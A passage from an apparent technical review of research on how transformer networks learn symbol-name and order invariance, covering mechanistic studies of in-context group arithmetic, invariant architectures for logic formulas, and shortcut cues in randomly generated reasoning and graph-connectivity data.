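Todd and colleagues also wrote each rule as a short program and measured what share of queries the five programs could solve, averaging over sequences of different lengths. On ordinary training sequences, the programs solved 90.4% of queries, and the network answered 92.4% correctly. Verbatim copying alone solved 67.9%. On sequences where copying was impossible, identity recognition solved 28.7% of queries, cancellation another 39.1% and associativity another 16.9%, for a total of 84.7%, and the network answered 87.3% correctly.

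These totals probably overstate how much of the network's behaviour the rules explain. The network may not solve a query the same way a program does, and it is unreliable on associativity. If it solves only about 60% of the queries that associativity covers, the explained share drops from 84.7% to roughly 78%, and the gap to the network's accuracy grows from under three points to about nine. The program printed in the paper for commutative copying also checks only whether the reversed fact is present, so it counts a query as solved even in a dihedral group, where the reversed fact may have a different answer.

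### Intervening in the network

Todd and colleagues altered the network's internal activity and observed how the answers changed to find out which rules it uses. For copying, they recorded the output of one attention head on a sequence where copying was possible, then inserted that output into a run on a sequence where copying wasn't possible. One head in the last layer raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08. The same head handles commutative copying, with an average effect of 0.48. It attends to the reversed fact only when the exact one is missing.

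The copying head makes systematic mistakes in dihedral groups. Rotating a triangle and then reflecting it generally gives a different result from reflecting it first, so ab and ba often differ. When only the reversed fact was available, the head's top-scoring answer was right 97% of the time in cyclic groups but only 32.5% in dihedral groups. In both kinds of group, the head nearly always gave the highest score to the token it attended to. When Todd and colleagues inserted a duplicate fact with a false answer, the head raised the scores of both the false and the true answers. The head alone follows a shortcut, and the network can be right on dihedral groups only because other parts of it correct the head's output.

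Identity recognition also has two parts. One head raises the scores of both letters in the query, and the copying head lowers the score of the letter that earlier facts show to be the identity. Todd and colleagues found a direction in the last attention layer's activity that separates queries containing the identity from other queries, whatever the letters and the group. When they added this direction to the activity on 5,000 sequences whose queries did not involve the identity, the network answered with one of the two query letters 99.2% of the time. When they also inserted a false fact that presented the left letter as the identity, the network answered with the right letter in 96.1% of cases. When the false fact presented the right letter as the identity, it answered with the left letter in 79.6% of cases.

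The evidence for cancellation closely matches the worked example. One head puts 74.4% of its attention on the answers of earlier facts that share the query's left letter, and lowers the scores of those answers. For the query mp=, these answers would be p and m. Another head puts 57.1% of its attention on the answers of facts that share the query's right letter, and lowers their scores too.

To test the rule as a whole, the researchers looked for a small part of the last attention layer's activity that represents the set of candidate letters. They transplanted that part from one sequence into another, and over 99% of the time the network gave the answer that follows from the first sequence's candidates and the second sequence's exclusions. They had fitted the transplanted part to produce this result, so the success rate alone is weak evidence. But the same fitting procedure failed at most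 other places in the network, which suggests that the representation is where they found it. A similar transplant of the exclusions worked only about 75% of the time across all queries, but almost perfectly when they left out queries involving the identity. This fits their finding that the network answers identity queries by a separate mechanism.

The letters are not quite interchangeable inside the network. Todd and colleagues never let the letter a stand for the identity during training. They trained simple classifiers to predict from the network's activity whether the facts ruled out a given letter. The classifiers were right 81–87% of the time for the other 15 letters and 77% of the time for a. They tentatively attribute the lower accuracy for a to this gap in the training data.

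### Learning the rules one at a time

The network acquired these abilities in the same order across training runs. It first learned where to place the equals signs and commas, then which letters belong to the same group. At about the same time, it began to favour the two query letters, which is enough to get about half of the identity queries right. It learned copying next, first verbatim and then commutative. Identity recognition and cancellation then improved together, possibly because both depend on lowering the scores of wrong answers. The network learned associativity last.

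How well a network learns associativity varies widely between training runs. Among networks of different sizes that scored at least 93% on held-out queries, accuracy on associativity ranged from 52% to 88%, with no clear relation to the number of layers. One network with the same dimensions as the main model reached 86%. The 60% figure therefore describes one trained network, and others can answer held-out queries equally well with a different mix of abilities.

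Mixing several groups in each sequence made the training task harder and raised the training loss, but networks trained this way learned to answer held-out queries sooner than a network that saw one group per sequence. Todd and colleagues point out that repeated facts are more common with only one group, so a network can solve more of the training data by copying.

### Groups and other structures absent from training

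There are five groups with eight elements. Two of them, C₈ and D₄, were in the training data, and the network was nearly perfect on the other three as well. Todd and colleagues then tried structures that lack some of the properties of a group:

- A *semigroup* is associative but needs no identity or inverses. With enough facts, the network was nearly perfect.
- A *quasigroup* obeys the cancellation law but need not be associative. Accuracy on held-out queries reached at most 50%.
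- A *magma* is a set with any operation at all. Accuracy on held-out queries was close to zero.

If a magma's table is filled at random, the visible products contain no information about a missing one, so no solver can do better than guess and the network's failure there doesn't count against it. Its accuracy was near zero, even lower than guessing would give, as one would expect if it kept excluding answers it had already seen in the same row or column. Quasigroups are more informative because elimination remains valid there. On quasigroup queries where elimination leaves exactly one candidate, the network's accuracy reached 100% at around 50 facts, so its cancellation rule works outside the groups it learned from. Success on semigroups need not mean that the network has learned associativity, because some semigroups are trivial, such as one in which xy is always x.

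This evidence suggests that the network learned a collection of partial rules. A general procedure would consider every group table consistent with the facts and give the answer on which they all agree. The difference matters even with three elements. Suppose the only facts are mk=m and pk=p, and the query is again mp=. The first fact excludes m, but none of the five rules, applied separately, can decide between k and p. Both facts show that k is the identity, so kp must be p. Since mp and kp must differ, the answer is k. This solution uses the identity rule to derive a new fact, then applies cancellation to it. The network's accuracy exceeds the five programs' coverage mainly in sequences with few facts. Combining rules in this way might explain some of that excess, and so might lucky guesses.

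### Whether relabelling caused the change of strategy

Todd and colleagues conclude that the strategies a transformer learns depend on the task, and that relations between symbols replace geometry when tokens have no fixed meaning. Their experiment supports this, but the comparison with the older work is not controlled. Power and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues trained networks that received only the query and had to store the whole table in their weights, while Todd and colleagues' network could also use up to 199 facts in its input. Either the access to these facts or the lack of fixed meanings could have changed the strategy.

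In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) gave networks one example of an ABA or ABB pattern, followed by the first two tokens of a second example, and trained them to supply the third. They kept the form of the task constant but varied the share of training tokens that always played the same role, either A or B, from 0% to 100%. The networks scored close to 100% on new sequences of the same kind at every setting, so accuracy alone could not distinguish them.

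To detect the difference, Li and Webb measured the network's average activity on the last token of the first example for each of the two patterns, then replaced one average with the other. If the network represents the pattern independently of the tokens, this swap should make it complete the second example according to the opposite pattern. It did so 98% of the time when no tokens had fixed roles, and almost never when all of them did. This is better evidence that stable meanings alone can change what a network learns.

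But stable meanings didn't always lead to failure. Li and Webb also tested networks on sequences where tokens with fixed roles swapped roles. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, a network that had seen only fixed roles failed this test, but networks with larger vocabularies passed it at every setting. Vocabulary size mattered even without fixed roles. Networks with 50 or 100 tokens first learned a solution that failed the intervention test, and learned the more abstract one only when training continued long after they had reached high accuracy. Networks without attention showed the same pattern, so Li and Webb attribute the outcome mainly to the diversity of the data. The role-swapping test reuses tokens from training, so these results don't contradict the theorems about fully connected networks and unseen symbols.

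A single network can also learn both strategies. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to compare items in an ordering, for example to infer from A > B and B > C that A > C. They first trained the networks to work through new orderings step by step, then on one fixed ordering of seven items. On the familiar items, accuracy rose with the distance between the two items, as expected if the network had placed them along a scale, where distant items are easier to tell apart. On new items, with the relations given in the input, accuracy fell with distance, because a longer chain of steps gives more chances for error. Fifteen of 18 large language models showed the same contrast without special training for the task.

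Russin and colleagues then tested the network on cases where the two strategies gave conflicting answers. They trained it on data in which one ordering was very frequent, and tested it with inputs that reversed that ordering. When the network answered immediately, its answers matched the input's ordering less often than chance for all but adjacent items. It could follow the input's ordering if it generated intermediate steps first, and it needed more steps for items that were further apart.

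## Models built to ignore names

Todd and colleagues changed the meaning of each letter from one training sequence to the next, which encourages a network to ignore names but doesn't force it to. Other researchers have instead built some or all of the invariance to names into the network before training.

### Alpha-equivalence

The logical formulas ∀x ∃y (y > x) and ∀u ∃v (v > u) both mean that every number has a larger one. Their variables are bound, which means that ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is") introduce them and they have no meaning outside the formula. Two formulas are alpha-equivalent if they differ only in the names of their bound variables. The renaming must again be one-to-one, because replacing both x and y with z gives ∀z ∃z (z > z), which is false.

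Most of the tests below use atomic propositions, which are letters standing for statements that can be true or false. The network receives a formula such as ¬a ∧ (a ∨ b), meaning "not a, and either a or b", and has to find values that make it true. Here, a must be false and b true. If a and b trade places, the formula becomes ¬b ∧ (b ∨ a) and the answer becomes b false and a true. The task is equivariant because the answer changes in the same way as the formula. Researchers in this field call these pairs of formulas and answers alpha-equivalent too.

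### A fresh embedding for every symbol in every sequence

In 2023, Huang, Zelikman and colleagues, in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, asked how well a model could predict text if no token had a fixed meaning. They call a language model lexinvariant if every one-to-one renaming π of the tokens leaves the probability of a text unchanged:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(π(x₁), …, π(xₙ)).

If the tokens are characters, "a big banana" has to be exactly as probable as "e cop cekeke".

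Their construction replaces the learned embeddings of an ordinary transformer with random vectors. For each training sequence, it draws a new vector for every token and uses it both to represent the token in the input and to score it as a possible next token. Predictions are exactly invariant to renaming only when averaged over all possible draws. For any single draw, renaming changes which vector each token gets, so the prediction may change slightly.

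Such a model has to infer from the text what each symbol stands for. Suppose a language has only two sentences, babbbb and ababab, and a model is given one of them with its letters possibly swapped. After "aba", the text could be ababab or a swapped babbbb, so b and a are equally likely to come next. After "abab", only ababab fits, and the next letter must be a. Huang and colleagues prove that an ideal lexinvariant model approaches the true language distribution in this way. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its average error per token falls below ε, with high probability, once the text is about d/ε⁴ tokens long, where d is the vocabulary size.

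"Lexinvariant Language Models" reports results for transformers with 150 million parameters trained on the Pile, a large collection of texts. With characters as tokens, the lexinvariant model reached a perplexity of 3.38 after 511 characters, compared with 2.00 for a standard model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gap narrowed much more slowly, because few tokens occur more than once in a text of that length.

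The lexinvariant model did better than the standard one when names carried no information. In one task, the input listed pairs of random symbols, such as A→2, C→4 and G→5, and the model had to give the partner of one of them. Among models trained on computer code with the 32,000-token vocabulary, the lexinvariant one was right 80.2% of the time and the standard one 4.25%. The symbols in these tests came from the training vocabulary, so the results don't show what happens when there are more symbols than in training. Huang and colleagues compared their model only with the standard one, not with one trained on renamed copies, although they describe their method as a very aggressive form of data augmentation.

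### A shared part and a random part

In a formula, the propositions are interchangeable but symbols such as ∧ are not. In *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, Işık, Cinbis and Gol (2025) therefore randomised only the embeddings of interchangeable tokens, and only part of each. All propositions share one learned part, which marks them as propositions, and each has its own random part, which distinguishes it from the others. Every other token has its own learned part and zeros in place of the random part. The random parts change at every training step, and adding a proposition after training only requires drawing another random part.

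The first test was copying. Işık and colleagues report that the network, after training on strings with at most 20 different characters, copied strings with up to 160 without error. The baselines also copied perfectly on the vocabularies they could handle, so this task didn't distinguish between the methods.

The two logic tasks were harder. One was to find values that satisfy a propositional formula. The other used linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as X ("at the next step"). The formula a ∧ Xb requires a to hold now and b at the next step, and the network has to write out a sequence of steps that satisfies it. Training formulas had at most five propositions and 35 symbols, while test formulas had up to ten propositions and 50 symbols. Işık and colleagues compared their network with three transformers that used ordinary learned embeddings:

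- The first trained on the same formulas and could not process more than five propositions.
- The second, the full-vocabulary baseline, trained on a new set of formulas with up to ten propositions.
- The third had embeddings for ten propositions and trained on renamed copies of the original formulas. It learned all ten names, but never saw more than five in one formula.

The network with random parts solved 77.7% of the propositional test formulas and 90.8% of the temporal ones. On both tasks, only the full-vocabulary baseline did better.

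### Measuring consistency under renaming

Işık and colleagues also introduced a measure called alpha-covariance. With five names available, there are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways to name the propositions in a formula that contains three. The experimenter runs the network on all 60 versions, undoes the renaming in each answer, and counts how many different answers remain. If n versions produce u different answers, the alpha-covariance is

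1 − (u − 1)/(n − 1).

A single answer gives 1, and 60 different answers give 0. Four answers give 1 − 3/59, or about 0.95.

The measure does not depend on whether the answers are correct, and it lowers the score of a network that gives different correct answers. For example, setting either a or b to true is enough to make a ∨ b true. The measure also does not depend on how often each answer occurs, so one deviation in 60 lowers the score as much as an even split between two answers.

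With random parts, invariance is only approximate, because renaming is equivalent to reshuffling the random vectors. On temporal formulas with ten propositions, the average alpha-covariance over 120 renamings was 28.3%, or about 86 different answers per formula. It was 25.6% with training on renamed copies and 28.4% for the full-vocabulary baseline. Many of the different answers were probably correct alternatives, since the network solved 90.8% of the whole test set.

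### One view of the input for each name

The third construction, by Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, uses no randomness. It makes a separate view of the input for each name, in which ● marks that name and ○ marks every other name. For ¬a ∧ (a ∨ b), the views are:

- for a: ¬● ∧ (● ∨ ○)
- for b: ¬○ ∧ (○ ∨ ●)

The network then works in three steps:

1. It processes every view separately with the same weights.
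2. It averages the views into a merged version. At each position that holds a name, the merged version keeps the result from that name's own view instead of the average. Every view can then draw on the merged version through attention.
3. To choose the next output token, it averages the scores of ordinary tokens over all views and takes the score of each name from that name's own view.

The second step is needed because a single view loses information. In the view for a, both b ∨ b and b ∨ c become ○ ∨ ○.

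This design makes the model exactly invariant to renaming. Swapping the names a and b only swaps their views. Each view still goes through the same computation, and an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the scores of a and b swap too. Apart from rounding errors, the answer to a renamed formula is always the renamed answer. Mitchell and Bowers used the same principle when they applied one filter to every row of their grid. All names share two embeddings, one for ● and one for ○, so adding a name adds a view but no parameters.

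An earlier transformer also had exact invariance. *Renamer* (Ankner, Renda and Carbin, 2023) showed that ordinary transformers don't become invariant to variable names just by training on tasks where names make no difference. Its invariant design reduced error by 25% to 53% on a task that involved simulating a computer processor, but the paper did not consider larger vocabularies.

Işık and Li trained on formulas with up to five propositions and tested on up to ten, as in the 2025 experiments. Their network solved 95.1% of the propositional formulas, compared with 77.7% for random parts. On validation formulas with ten propositions, it scored 97.6% and beat the full-vocabulary baseline, which scored 87.9% despite having trained on such formulas. It solved 90.5% of the temporal logic formulas, about the same as the other methods. Işık and Li used validation formulas with ten propositions to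 choose between versions of their design, so the larger vocabulary influenced the design, though not the training of the weights.

### Built-in invariance as a control

Comparing an ordinary network with one that is exactly invariant to renaming can help explain the ordinary network's errors. If both fail, the invariant network's errors can't be due to the choice of names, so the difficulty must lie in the computation. If the invariant network succeeds where an ordinary network trained on the same data fails, the ordinary network probably relied on names.

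Işık and Li ran two experiments that show both outcomes. In the first, they renamed the propositions in the training data so that they always first appeared in the answer in the same order. This doesn't affect the logic, but it lets a network learn the usual order instead of working out which name belongs where. In the second, they kept the original names and used only a tenth of the training data. The table gives accuracy on the standard test formulas, which had at most five propositions.

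| Network | Propositional, fixed order | Propositional, a tenth of the data | Temporal, fixed order | Temporal, a tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.6% | 63.3% | 34.1% | 87.5% |
| Trained on renamed copies | 93.9% | 57.5% | 98.0% | 89.5% |
| Random parts | 93.3% | 55.2% | 95.9% | 87.3% |
| Exact invariance | 98.0% | 70.4% | 98.2% | 93.5% |

With unmodified training data, the ordinary network scored 95.6% on propositional formulas and 98.2% on temporal ones, so the fixed order made it fail on most formulas it could otherwise solve. The exactly invariant network was unaffected, because it can't distinguish the usual order of names from any other.

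That comparison alone doesn't prove that names were the cause, since the invariant network also has a different architecture. Training the ordinary network on renamed copies is a cleaner control because it changes only the data. This restored most of the lost accuracy on propositional formulas and nearly all of it on temporal ones, so the ordinary network had relied on names. The remaining four-point gap between this network and the invariant one on propositional formulas may be due to either names or architecture.

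When trained on a tenth of the data, the exactly invariant network still failed on almost 30% of propositional formulas. Names can't explain those errors. The same design reached 98% with the full training set, even in the fixed order, so the smaller set had too few examples for it to learn the computation. Making a network less sensitive to names also doesn't always make it more accurate. On the smaller set, networks trained on renamed copies or with random parts were less accurate than the ordinary network, although they were far more consistent under renaming. On formulas with five propositions, training on renamed copies gave an alpha-covariance of 95.1%, compared with 53.3% for the ordinary network.

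The invariant network can also fail because of its design rather than the task. When Işık and Li removed attention to the merged version, the views could no longer exchange information, and accuracy on the wider propositional test fell from 95.1% to 72.4%. The network was still exactly invariant, but it could no longer relate one proposition to another. The guarantee of invariance also covers only which names appear, not how many. A network trained on five views may fail on ten because it has never had to combine so many.

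A model can be highly accurate without being built to ignore names. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a general-purpose language model, solved 99.5% of a smaller sample of the wider propositional test, a higher share than Işık and Li's network, but it solved only 81.5% of the temporal formulas.

### What the guarantee costs

These models can't use whatever information names carry. Huang and colleagues consider full lexinvariance unsuitable for most practical tasks, because the input would have to define every word and state every fact that the model needs. They also tried a compromise that randomises each token's embedding with a probability of 20% and otherwise uses the learned one. On BIG-bench, a collection of language tasks, this was 25% more likely to improve performance than to harm it. Names can be useful even where a computer treats them as arbitrary. Işık and colleagues describe a program with one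 variable named after an electricity bill and another named after a water bill. Swapping the names throughout wouldn't change what the program computes, but it would mislead anyone who relied on them to understand it.

Unless a model is fully lexinvariant, its designer also has to specify in advance which symbols are interchangeable, as with Mitchell and Bowers's networks. That is easy for propositions in logic and the digits in a Sudoku, but harder for ordinary text.

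Işık and Li's design also can't invent new variables, as writing a program or proof often requires, because it creates views only for names in the input. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of names. Ten names were manageable, but Işık and Li expect the hundreds of variables in some programs and proofs to require too much computation.

Işık and Li also converted an existing transformer to a simpler form of the design that leaves out the merged version. They reused one proposition's learned embedding for ● and another's for ○, then trained the network briefly on the original task. The original network couldn't process more than five propositions. After one pass through the training data, the converted network solved 85.9% of the wider temporal test and 70.1% of the propositional one, close to what the same simplified design achieved when trained from scratch.

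## Shuffled order and randomly drawn inputs

A network that is exactly invariant to symbol names can still exploit symbol order, because renaming leaves every symbol in its place. In the repeated-letter example, sorting put equal letters side by side. Logic problems have a similar weakness if their premises are listed in the order a proof uses them.

### How order gives answers away

Suppose a is true, the rules are a → b, b → c and c → d, and the question is whether d is true. A solver that reads the rules once from left to right, and marks each conclusion as soon as its premise is marked, reaches d in a single pass. If the rules come in reverse order, the first pass marks only b, and the solver needs three passes to reach d. Shuffling the rules exposes a network that has learned only the single pass, because it can reach d in just one of the six orders. With five rules, it could do so in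 only one of 120.

Node numbers can also reveal answers. If the program that generates the graphs numbers nodes in order as it builds each path, linked nodes tend to have consecutive numbers, and a network can guess a path from the numbers alone. Randomly renumbering the nodes removes this cue.

Experimenters can also vary the order in training. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) describes training GPT-2 on multi-step problems with up to five premise orders for each problem template, so that the model could learn to reason without a fixed order. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) presents a logic problem generator that samples uniformly to prevent positional shortcuts and uses made-up words as predicates.

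### Can a transformer undo a shuffle?

Putting the items into a standard order, such as alphabetical order, before solving the problem guarantees that their original order makes no difference. Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025), in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, studied a simplified version of this step, in which the network receives a shuffled list and a description of the shuffle and has to restore the original list.

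The original list is a matrix Y with d rows, one for each item. The shuffle is a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere. The input consists of the d rows of P followed by the d rows of the shuffled list PY. The transpose of a permutation matrix undoes the permutation, so the right answer is

Y = Pᵀ(PY).

The theorem concerns decoder-only transformers, the type behind most large language models. Their causal mask lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. Alur and colleagues simplify the network by keeping only the attention layers and storing each layer's output beside the earlier ones instead of adding it to them. They prove that for any number of layers, any weights and any shuffle that moves at least one item, there is a list Y that the network fails to write out in order anywhere in its internal activity.

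For example, suppose the list A B C is shuffled to C A B. Positions 1 to 3 of the input describe the shuffle, and positions 4 to 6 hold C, A and B. The restored list takes up three of the six positions, with A first, so A has to appear at position 4 or earlier. But A is at position 5 in the input, and the mask stops earlier positions from drawing on it. If another item replaced A, the activity at those positions would stay the same, so it can't be right in both cases. More layers don't help, because the same mask applies in each. The general proof works the same way, since any shuffle that changes the order moves at least one item to a later place, and undoing it means moving that item back to an earlier place.

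Alur and colleagues show that two layers are enough if three "scratch" tokens are added at positions 7 to 9. These tokens contain no information, but they give the network room to write A, B and C at positions that can all draw on the whole input. The first layer attaches to each shuffled item the row of P that encodes its original place. In the second layer, the first scratch token attends to the item originally in place 1, the next to the item originally in place 2, and so on. Two layers are also enough if the mask is removed.

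Alur and colleagues trained two such networks, identical except for the mask, on lists of ten items. The mean squared error was about 2.5 with the mask, the same as for random guessing, and about 0.00015 without it. The theorem alone doesn't predict an error as large as 2.5, because the mask blocks only the items that have to move forward.

### What follows for order invariance

Restoring a standard order is sufficient for invariance but not necessary. Suppose an attention head at the last position gives equal weight to every letter in a list. Its output is the average of the letters' embeddings, which is the same in any order. If the embeddings are one-hot codes, this average gives the frequency of each letter, so later layers can detect a repeat without sorting the list. A transformer with a causal mask can therefore be exactly invariant to order on some tasks, despite the theorem.

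The theorem rules out restoring the list in a single pass with no spare positions. It doesn't show that language models can't sort, because a model that writes its answer one token at a time gains a new position with every token, and each new position can draw on the whole input. The theorem is also compatible with Musat and colleagues' analysis of inverting a permutation, where the network only had to predict the next token after a list.

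Alur and colleagues conjecture that spare positions may partly explain why language models reason better when they generate intermediate text, even if that text contains no useful intermediate results. Their construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Their task is also easier in one respect than the practical one, because it includes a description of the shuffle, which a language model doesn't get when it has to put premises into a standard order.

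### A preference for functions that ignore order

Lavie, Gur-Ari and Ringel (2024), in *Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers*, argue that transformers tend to favour functions that ignore order. Their argument concerns how many examples a network needs to learn a function, whereas Alur and colleagues' theorem concerns what a network can compute with any choice of weights.

Lavie and colleagues analyse a network with one transformer block in the limit of infinite width, trained by gradient descent with added noise. In this limit, the function to be learned splits into independent components. Each component has a number λ that measures how strongly the architecture and the data favour it. After N examples, the network has learned a fraction

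λ / (λ + σ²/N)

of the component, where σ² is the variance of the noise. Learning most of it therefore takes more than about σ²/λ examples.

The network uses the same weights at every position, and the numbers that encode positions are initially drawn at random from the same distribution. Shuffling all the tokens except the last, where the network makes its prediction, therefore leaves the untrained network statistically unchanged. If shuffling also leaves the data distribution unchanged, components that it can turn into one another must have the same λ. The values of λ add up to about 1, so a component in a family of m such components has a λ of at most about 1/m and needs at least about mσ² examples.

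A component that ignores order forms a family of its own, so m is 1. If the sequence has 100 tokens before the last and only two possible symbols, the components that depend on the symbol at one particular position, compared with the average over all positions, form a family of 99. The next family, whose components depend on pairs of positions, has 4,850 members. The bound shows that functions sensitive to order are hard to learn, but it doesn't show that every function that ignores order is easy to learn.

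This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because Lavie and colleagues' network predicts only from the last token, which can draw on all the others even with a causal mask. Their result is also a preference, which enough data can overcome, so it is compatible with the sensitivity of language models to the order of premises and answer options. It also assumes that the training data are equally likely in any order. Sorted lists and premises in order of use violate that assumption, so the result doesn't apply where positional shortcuts are most likely. Lavie and colleagues did find signs of an approximate symmetry under shuffling in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which suggests that the analysis may be somewhat relevant to ordinary language.

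### When node numbers are part of the task

Renumbering the nodes of a graph is not always valid. Kujawa, Poole and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions*, trained networks to imitate two classical algorithms. Bellman–Ford finds the path with the lowest total edge weight from a starting node to every other node. Depth-first search follows edges as far as it can, backtracks at dead ends, and restarts from an unvisited node when it can reach no new nodes. For both algorithms, the network outputs each node's "parent", the node from which the path or search reached it.

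The total weight of a path doesn't depend on how the nodes are numbered, so a valid set of shortest paths stays valid after renumbering. The correct answer for depth-first search can change, because Kujawa and colleagues require the search to restart at the lowest-numbered unvisited node. Suppose a graph has nodes 0, 1 and 2 and a single one-way edge from 2 to 1. The search visits 0, restarts at 1, and then restarts at 2, so no node has another node as its parent. If we swap the numbers 1 and 2, the edge leads from 1 to 2. The search now restarts at 1 and reaches 2 from there, so the parent of 2 is 1, and the old answer is wrong even after its nodes are correctly renumbered.

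Kujawa and colleagues renumbered test graphs five times to see whether a standard network would produce several different correct solutions. They write that the Bellman–Ford solutions stayed correct, and attribute some of the loss of accuracy on depth-first search to the restart rule. But in their table, accuracy for Bellman–Ford is only 30% on five-node graphs and 0% on 16-node graphs, compared with 10% and 1% for depth-first search. These figures are hard to reconcile with the text, so the experiment is better evidence about which renumberings are admissible than about how well the network performs on them.

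Ties cause a related problem. In a triangle, a depth-first search from node 0 can visit node 1 or node 2 next, and both choices are valid. CLRS, the standard benchmark in this field, breaks ties with a fixed rule, so a network can give a valid answer that doesn't match the reference solution. For their own method, Kujawa and colleagues ran each algorithm 20 times with random tie-breaking, trained the network on the resulting distribution of parents, and accepted any valid solution.

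### Two ways to draw a random logic problem

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* that drawing inputs at random does not remove all such cues. Their problems consist of facts ("Alice is happy"), rules ("if happy and tall, then kind") and a question about whether a given adjective follows. Each problem uses between 5 and 30 adjectives, whose ordinary meanings play no role, and a proof needs at most six steps.

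The researchers used BERT, a transformer language model from 2018. They first proved that it has enough capacity by choosing weights by hand that carry out forward chaining, which repeatedly applies the rules to the known facts and adds whatever follows. The hand-built model solved every problem of up to ten steps. Then they trained BERT on problems from one of two random generators:

- *Rule-priority* sampling draws the facts and rules first, then works out which adjectives follow.
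- *Label-priority* sampling first decides at random which adjectives are true, then draws facts and rules consistent with that choice.

Each generator can produce every problem in the set, and Zhang and colleagues drew 560,000 examples from each. The table gives accuracy by the number of reasoning steps a problem requires.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
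| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

The rules of logic are the same for both generators, so a model that had learned forward chaining would do equally well on both. A model trained on a mixture of the two reached 95.6% accuracy on new six-step problems from that mixture. When the researchers changed the label-priority generator slightly, so that problems tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2%.

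A generator that can produce every problem may still rarely produce the ones that distinguish one rule from another. For example, random sampling can produce every pair of numbers in György and colleagues' comparison task, but it very rarely draws the equal pairs, on which their two rules give different answers.

### Why balancing one cue leaves the others

Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to features of a problem that correlate with the answer. The simplest is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make new conclusions provable and never invalidates an old proof, so the answer tends to be "yes" more often in problems with more rules. Among rule-priority problems, the answer was "yes" for 49.9% of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. Renaming the adjectives or shuffling the rules doesn't change the number of rules, so neither test can expose a network that relies on this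 cue.

To remove the link between the number of rules and the answer, the researchers discarded examples until "yes" and "no" were equally common for every number of rules up to 80. BERT trained on the original data scored 95.5% on six-step problems from the original distribution but 88.3% on balanced ones. Training on balanced data raised the score on balanced problems to 94.4%, so these problems were not simply too hard for the network. It also raised accuracy on six-step label-priority problems from 57.3% to 68.1%, which is still far from reliable.

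Other cues remain because they vary among problems with the same number of rules. More facts also make a conclusion more likely to be provable, while rules with more conditions make it less likely. Exactly half the answers in a dataset can be "yes" at every number of rules, even if most of the "yes" answers come from problems with many facts.

Balancing several features together quickly becomes expensive. If a share p of the problems with a given combination of features has the answer "yes", and p is more than half, keeping equal numbers of both answers leaves only 2(1 − p) of them. The generator therefore has to produce

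1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many problems. Among rule-priority problems with 15 facts, p is 0.908, so the factor is about 5.5. Restricting these to a narrow range of average rule length raises p to 0.975 and the factor to 20. For those that also have exactly 58 rules, p is 0.991 and the factor is about 56. These factors are minimums, because other combinations may be more unbalanced. Some useful features may also be too complex for anyone to think of, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all of them is infeasible.

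### Writing out the steps

György and colleagues followed up this work in 2025. They trained a transformer on rule-priority problems and tested it on both rule-priority and label-priority ones, and it scored 100% on one generator and 99.9% on the other. Each training example included a written trace of forward chaining, which states the known facts, applies one rule, adds the new fact and repeats. The same kind of model trained to answer directly did much worse on both generators, so the improvement came from the traces. With a trace, the network has to learn only a single step at a time instead of fitting several steps into one pass through its layers.

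György and colleagues also cite a 2023 result by Guy Van den Broeck, one of Zhang's co-authors, who started with a transformer whose weights solved a logic task exactly. Further training on examples of the task, with the usual next-token objective, could destroy that solution. The difficulty of learning forward chaining therefore lies both in finding the right weights and in keeping them, since ordinary training can move a network away from them.

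### Choosing which random inputs to keep

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, found another cue that remains when inputs are drawn at random, and a way to weaken it without balancing. They trained two-layer transformers to decide, for every pair of nodes in a graph, whether a path connects them. The training graphs had 20 nodes, with an 8% chance of an edge between any two. The network nearly always got every pair right on new random graphs, but almost never did on graphs made of two separate chains, or of two separate groups that each had all their nodes linked to one another.

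The shortcut is to count each node's edges. In a random graph, two nodes with many edges usually have a path between them. In the graph with two dense groups, every node has many edges, but no path leads from one group to the other. Renumbering the nodes doesn't change how many edges each has, so a network that uses this shortcut can be perfectly equivariant. Ye and colleagues prove that, for a simplified transformer with non-negative weights, equivariance in every layer allows two kinds of computation. One passes information only along edges, and the other adds up information from all nodes regardless of edges, which yields the edge counts.

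The first kind can carry out a correct algorithm. Let A be a matrix with a 1 wherever two nodes are linked, and 1s along the diagonal. An entry of Aᵏ is positive exactly when a path of at most k steps connects the corresponding two nodes. Each attention layer multiplies three copies of its input, which triples the path length the network can cover, so a network with L layers can handle paths of up to 3ᴸ steps. Ye and colleagues proved that this limit is exact for the simplified transformer and observed the same limit in a standard one.

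A two-layer network can therefore follow paths of up to nine steps. If a training graph contains connected nodes that are further apart, the algorithm gives the wrong answer for them, and only the edge-counting shortcut can reduce the error. Disconnected graphs favour the algorithm, because the shortcut wrongly treats nodes in different parts as connected. The balance between the two kinds of graph determines which method the network learns.

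When Ye and colleagues removed every training graph with a shortest path longer than nine steps, the standard transformer also succeeded on the two chains. Each chain had ten nodes, so its ends were nine steps apart, which was always within the network's capacity. The original training data had therefore caused the failure. For the simplified transformer, a small share of training graphs with paths over the limit did no harm, but the network also failed when trained only on graphs with paths well under the limit, because it didn't generalise to longer ones.

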